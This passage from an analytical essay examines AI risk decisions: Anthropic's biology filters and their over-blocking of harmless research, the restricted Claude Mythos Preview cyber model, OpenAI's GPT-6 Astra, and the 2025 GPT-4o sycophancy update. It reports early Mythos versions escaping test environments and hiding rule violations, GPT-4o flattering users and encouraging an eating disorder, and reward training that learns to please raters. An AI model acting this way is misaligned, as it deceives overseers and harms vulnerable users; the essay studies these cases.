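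*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the same month as the laboratory trial. In the study, 57 novices worked on written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with AI also beat experts without it, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. On many tests the models did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

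Models of that generation greatly improved what novices could work out on paper, but improved what they could do in a laboratory much less, perhaps hardly at all. How dangerous that makes a model depends on whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of laboratory skill holds attackers back, and no trial has measured that.

### The case for acting without proof

Anthropic's decision rests on an old argument about precaution. Let p be the probability that the model, without a safeguard, leads to a catastrophe in a given year. Let L be the loss if it does, r the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and C the yearly cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

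p × r × L > C

A small p can satisfy this if L is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1 in 10,000, L is $1 trillion, and the safeguard halves the risk and costs $20 million a year. It then prevents an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $50 million, which is more than it costs, although in almost every year the loss would not have occurred even without it.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. If it were one in a million, the same safeguard would prevent an expected loss of only $500,000 and waste most of its cost. An uplift trial can't measure p, because p also depends on how many people want to attack and how many of them would try. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a trial translates into the real world. And if any guess at p is acceptable when L is large enough, the argument seems to justify closing university libraries too.

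Part of this can be answered, because the decision requires only a view on whether p exceeds C / (r × L), which is 1 in 25,000 in the example, not an exact value of p. People who disagree widely about p may still agree on which side of that threshold it falls. Waiting for proof means acting as though p is low. The formula also limits caution, because in the example a safeguard costing more than $50 million would fail the test. Closing libraries would fail it too, since that would cost a great deal and remove little risk while the same books are available elsewhere.

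The case for the protections is stronger because Anthropic could reverse them, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Still, when serious estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold, the formula does not give a clear answer, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

For Opus 4, the argument is fairly strong even with weak evidence, mainly because the safeguards imposed little burden. They covered a narrow class of content, and Anthropic expected them to add only moderately to computing costs and to catch legitimate questions occasionally.

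It is harder to say whether the safeguards worked. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the figure mostly reflects other models. It does point to a limit on r, since a would-be attacker blocked by one company can try another's model.

Later evidence has not shown whether the precaution was necessary. In September 2026 Anthropic stated that Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). But the reason for the ASL-3 safeguards was the risk from novices, which that statement does not address.

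### What filters cost biologists

The safeguards disrupted legitimate use much more with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model that Anthropic released in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained that harmless requests triggered the classifiers and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

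In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these handovers by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning they could be used for good or harm. If so, most of what the first version had blocked was harmless.

Anthropic had expected this. It launched with such a broad filter because a precise one would have taken weeks or months longer, and everyone outside biology would have had to wait for it. This is a good defence of a temporary measure, but a weaker one where users are still shut out. After the update, Fable 5 continued to hand over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Professional biologists and drug developers might do the most good with a better model, but Anthropic conceded that they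 could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

Better filters can only partly separate legitimate research from misuse, because some legitimate research is dangerous. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic has started to check who is asking as well as what they ask. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

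Vetting establishes who people are, but not what they intend. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research that it had stopped, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts. One user had wanted help with a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. The research might have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate. The cases are therefore poor evidence for either side, because Anthropic may have disrupted plots or taken a tool away from scientists.

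### Where the thresholds stood in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and reports that it has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5. The doubt that surrounded Opus 4 now concerns experts and new weapons rather than novices and known ones.

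In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that the underlying model, Mythos 5, was still below the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In 2025, substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme would have met the description of ASL-4.

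The wording of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet it now, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It reads more like a higher bar, though the old wording was too vague to compare easily.

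In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams, some of them specialists, worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scientific problems. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both results rely on guesses about how the work would have gone without the model, which a control group would measure directly. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

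In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wanted Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold.

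## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a model withheld because it could find and exploit software flaws

Anthropic never established whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. Its next big restriction concerned hacking, and it had firmer evidence for that one. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public.

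According to Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many of them it also built an exploit, a working way to use the flaw in an attack.

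Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any company that builds a model that is good enough at programming will also make it good at hacking, even without intending to.

Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes was the company's first for a model it was not making commercially available. A summary of the card by hugobowne, in *Overview*, reports that Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, although its scaling policy did not require this. On misalignment, the summary reports that Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than its predecessors, but that early versions had broken out of test environments and covered up rule violations, and that a more capable model can do more damage in a rare lapse.

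OpenAI had also warned of a danger when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but its warning was a forecast. Anthropic could point to specific software flaws and was already reporting them to the people who could fix them.

### The terms of access

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The rest build or maintain critical software. The organisations could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain.

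Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that in May Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share important findings with people outside the programme. By then, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

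### The defenders-first argument

The case for Glasswing is that if defenders get the model first, they can remove many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with it. A model that finds flaws can help attackers exploit them or help developers fix them. Once users have installed a developer's patch (a fix) for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's model is.

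Just Security considers this approach uniquely suited to hacking, because a model can help defenders patch software flaws almost as readily as it helps attackers exploit them. It warns that other dangers may need a different response. For example, a model's ability to design a pathogen would not protect anyone against that pathogen.

The argument depends on patches reaching users before attackers get a comparable model. It also requires that defenders find mostly the same flaws as attackers would, and that the people responsible for vulnerable software are among those with access.

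Fixing only some of the flaws may help very little, because an attacker often needs just one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting each one, independently. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If defenders fix half the flaws, the chance is still 92%. If they fix 90, it falls to 40%. Defenders can do better by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, but if their head start ends when the work is half done, they may get much less than half the benefit of finishing it.

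### The public version and the restricted version

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) said that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking and chemistry to a weaker model, as it did with biology. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also passed on requests that might help someone copy its abilities into another model.

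The design is a fairly good answer to suspicions about the short interval, because it handed requests on dangerous topics to a model that was already on sale. If the handover always worked, Fable 5 would add almost no hacking risk. The remaining risk comes from people who disguise a request well enough to get an answer from the stronger model.

Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. US export controls later interrupted access for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Glasswing expanded to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. In October Anthropic opened a larger, three-tier verification programme, where security teams can apply for the level of access their work needs. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did.

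Anthropic now relies on safeguards for much of the protection that withholding Mythos Preview provided in April. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which went on general sale in September, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the model now on sale is better at hacking without its safeguards than the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

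### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and released it on 3 September after the delay in August. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before release.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. It adds that Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Two months later, Anthropic held back the release of Mythos Preview but not the training of its successors.

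The public version of Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI points out that its published hacking scores for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they overstate the abilities an ordinary customer gets.

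Astra's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of models already available, supports this division. By September, people could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A criminal with poorly protected targets would therefore have gained little from Astra. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Most of Astra's additional risk lay in attacks on well-defended systems, and OpenAI held back roughly the capabilities that would help with those attacks.

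### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Many security professionals suspected a marketing motive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another big advance from the same month, was about three months ahead.

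The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that the new model's advantage in finding flaws was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

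Schneier therefore had a good point about finding flaws, but the case for withholding Mythos Preview rests mainly on its ability to exploit them. Releasing it in April might have helped attackers find flaws only slightly more than GPT-5.5 did, but it might have advanced their ability to exploit them by about four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and found that it could exploit systems with weak security. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-defended targets.

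Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about trust. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash and has not changed it since, but does not show whether the finding was important.

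Some observers saw that the warnings could help sales but still thought the policy was sensible. *Behold Mythos!* acknowledges the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to convince the market it had the most powerful technology, but considers it reasonable to sell a version with safeguards and limit access to the full one while security teams are still working.

### Who gets left out

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. Just Security raises concerns about the schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong defences or that run old systems that no longer receive patches. These organisations may move to services run by the few companies with early access, which would improve their security but concentrate responsibility for it. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

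The best reply is that the big firms' software runs on everyone else's machines. A school benefits from a safer browser without using Mythos Preview, but a hospital whose operating system no longer gets updates does not benefit in this way, and the restriction offers it only a delay. The later expansion to 150 more organisations and the lower price have only partly weakened this objection.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5, so the system would pass some legitimate security work to the weaker model. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

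This problem is hard to solve by design, because a request to test a network's defences can look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that only knowing the user's intent can separate the two. Vetting users is a reasonable substitute, since a company can at least prove that it owns the network. But vetting favours organisations with the time and paperwork to apply, and a volunteer who maintains one small piece of software may have neither.

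Open-weight models are much fairer in this respect, but they give attackers the same advantages as everyone else. Anyone can adapt them and run them privately without sharing their data, and no provider can withdraw them.

### How many months the restriction bought

Uren mainly argues that withholding such models is futile. He wrote in June 2026, days after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He argued that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that free models keep improving. He therefore thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have a Mythos-level model, and stop fighting what he calls "an unwinnable battle" to keep such models from criminals.

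Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. In October, when the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months. These estimates come from different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened.

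If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by six to seven months, one would match it between early October and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend. AISI cautions that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

When open models catch up, the ability also becomes much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. The safeguards on the open models hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

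Uren is right that restriction can't last, but this doesn't make it futile. He acknowledges that the open model he discusses was not as good as its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. The preparation he recommends takes time, and AISI values the gap between open and closed models because it gives defenders that time. Withholding a model conflicts with preparing only if people treat it as a reason to neglect preparation.

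AISI lists changes to training as one way to make open models less risky. For example, a developer could leave cyberattack material out of the training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, not just remove the refusals.

But filtering would probably remove only part of the danger if hacking skill comes mostly from general coding skill, as Anthropic believes it did in Mythos Preview. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's old model passes 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its new model would pass 80% without filtering and 70% with it. The filtered model is safer than the unfiltered one, but it still passes three and a half times as many tasks as the old model.

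The marginal risk of such a release depends on what it is compared with. In the example, the risk is large compared with that of the developer's own previous model, but it may be small if people can already download another model that passes 70% of the tasks. The open model is riskier than a closed model with the same score because its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it.

### What defenders fixed in the meantime

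Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By late May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. It does publish running totals for open-source software, which it has searched with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The May figures below come from a notice by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

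| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The number of patches grew more than sixfold, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. In the November count, near the end of the period when an open-weight model was expected to match Mythos Preview, about seven in eight of the reported flaws still had no known patch.

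In May, Anthropic had explained why the number was low. By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most reports were still recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the count is probably too low. Anthropic also acknowledged the more serious problem that volunteers already had more reports than they could handle, many of them worthless and written by AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

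Outsiders have counted even fewer patches. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, tracks Glasswing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard listed 629. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the difference.

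The ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, probably mostly because Anthropic had been counting its own findings twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company had already listed under another entry. VulnCheck also took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence for that concern, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

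The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks, because many unpatched flaws are probably not worth an attacker's time. Garrity found that among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 later reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

VulnCheck goes further and argues that the danger never materialised, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited 5% to 6% of known flaws, which would be about 22 to 27 of these. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, that early patching worked, or that attackers have not got round to them yet. In any case, it covers only flaws that defenders found first, so it can't show what attackers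 would have found if they had used the model themselves.

Companies that maintain their own code did far better than volunteers at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

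Defenders did some of the fastest patching without the withheld model. In three weeks, business customers of a tool called Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that defenders could have started much earlier, and that the announcement of Mythos Preview may have helped by persuading them to begin.

CyberScoop raises a related doubt about large organisations, which need approval from several layers of management before they change a working system, whereas attackers can act without approval. Anthropic also didn't direct most of its spending at the bottleneck, since it offered 25 times as much in free use of the model as it gave to open-source security groups. More money for maintainers might have improved security more than a few extra months of secrecy.

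A patch protects nobody until users install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

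## GPT-4o in 2025: a flattering update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. No malicious person was involved, unlike in the misuse Anthropic feared when it restricted Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

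In one exchange, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement to continue and got it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits the example to Bloomberg.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described the training, the tests and the decision to release the update.

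### How ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such an update, it first trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI has to decide how much each one counts.

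The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people may approve of an answer because it flatters them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can learn to exploit its raters' quirks instead of giving better answers.

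Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and put their savings into a business with a flawed plan. An accurate answer points out the flaw, and 60% of the people who rate it approve. A pleasing answer praises the user's courage, and 80% approve. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If approval is the only reward, and the model gives the pleasing answer with probability p, its average reward is

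0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

This rises with p, so training pushes the model towards giving the pleasing answer every time.

A second signal, which scores accuracy, might give 0.9 to the accurate answer and 0.5 to the pleasing one. Which answer scores higher overall then depends on how much each signal counts.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for accurate answer | Reward for pleasing answer | Training favours |
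|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 | accurate |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 | accurate |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.71 | pleasing |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 | pleasing |

The preference flips when user ratings count for more than two thirds of the reward. Near that point, a small change in the reward weights can turn an honest model into a flattering one. This fits OpenAI's account that several modest changes combined to make the model flattering, although the company did not disclose the weights it used.

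### Why the update shipped

OpenAI had run automated tests on the update before release, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

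The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. In the example above, a model that always flatters would get 80% approval and an honest one 60%, so flattery would look like a big improvement in the test. Testing with more users would only have made the approval figures more precise.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, came closer to finding the fault. Some reported that this model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because its test results were good, and later described this as the wrong call.

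The choice is understandable, since a company that blocked every update a tester had doubts about might release very few. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch to look into those doubts, because a change to a chatbot's personality was hardly urgent.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could end the episode in about five days only because it hosted the model itself.

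OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
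- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training, improve its automated and A/B tests, and let users choose among several personalities. The first change on the list matters most, but OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much. In 2026, however, it did show that behaviour could stop a launch when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions.

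### What flattery does to people

Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed. There is better evidence on the general effects of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and ran two experiments on people. *Science* published an expanded version with a third experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

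The researchers first measured how often the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Some of those answers may have been fair, since a forum can be too harsh, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about half of the posters.

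A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The models' endorsement rate was 47%, counting only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they also counted implicit approval.

In the experiments, people got either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic response to a personal conflict. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table compares those who got the sycophantic response with those who didn't.

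| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict of their own | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly weakened these effects. The chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so these effects do not require an unusually flattering model.

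People also trusted the sycophantic answers more and, in the 2025 version of the study, rated their quality about 9% higher. This supports the worked example's assumption that flattery earns better ratings, though the real gap may be smaller than the one invented for the example.

These experiments measured what people felt and intended right after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised. The effects were much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose fairly mild conflicts, and some people confide in a chatbot for months.

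In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users might be especially vulnerable. In a given week, by its estimate, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users that August, so the second figure amounts to over a million people.

Small failure rates matter at this scale. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of those people, it would fail more than 10,000 of them every week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Any group as large as ChatGPT's users includes many people in crisis, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell.

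### Lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the suit is about the earlier GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and later modified. His parents allege that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and make them emotionally dependent. If they are right, OpenAI did not remove the problem by restoring an earlier version in April.

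The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, claim in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was to present a rival model, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also claim that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The one-week claim relies on press reports.

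Another allegation rests on test scores that OpenAI published. GPT-4o scored 100% in a category of self-harm tests that, according to the lawyers, used a single message at a time. When OpenAI tested it with longer conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Single-message tests would miss this problem, and Adam exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT over several months.

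The parents also object to a change OpenAI made to its rules just before the launch. OpenAI had previously instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. It now instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not end the conversation. The parents' lawyers say this put engagement before safety. The new rule is reasonable in that a flat refusal could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, but it makes reliable behaviour in long conversations much more important.

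In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In December, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said her son had killed her and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the heirs allege that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. If that is true, the harm reached someone who was not part of his conversations with ChatGPT.

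A California judge combined 12 cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding in February 2026. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) recommended San Francisco as the venue and put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide who was right.

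State governments have made similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October. These eight accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. They also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged.

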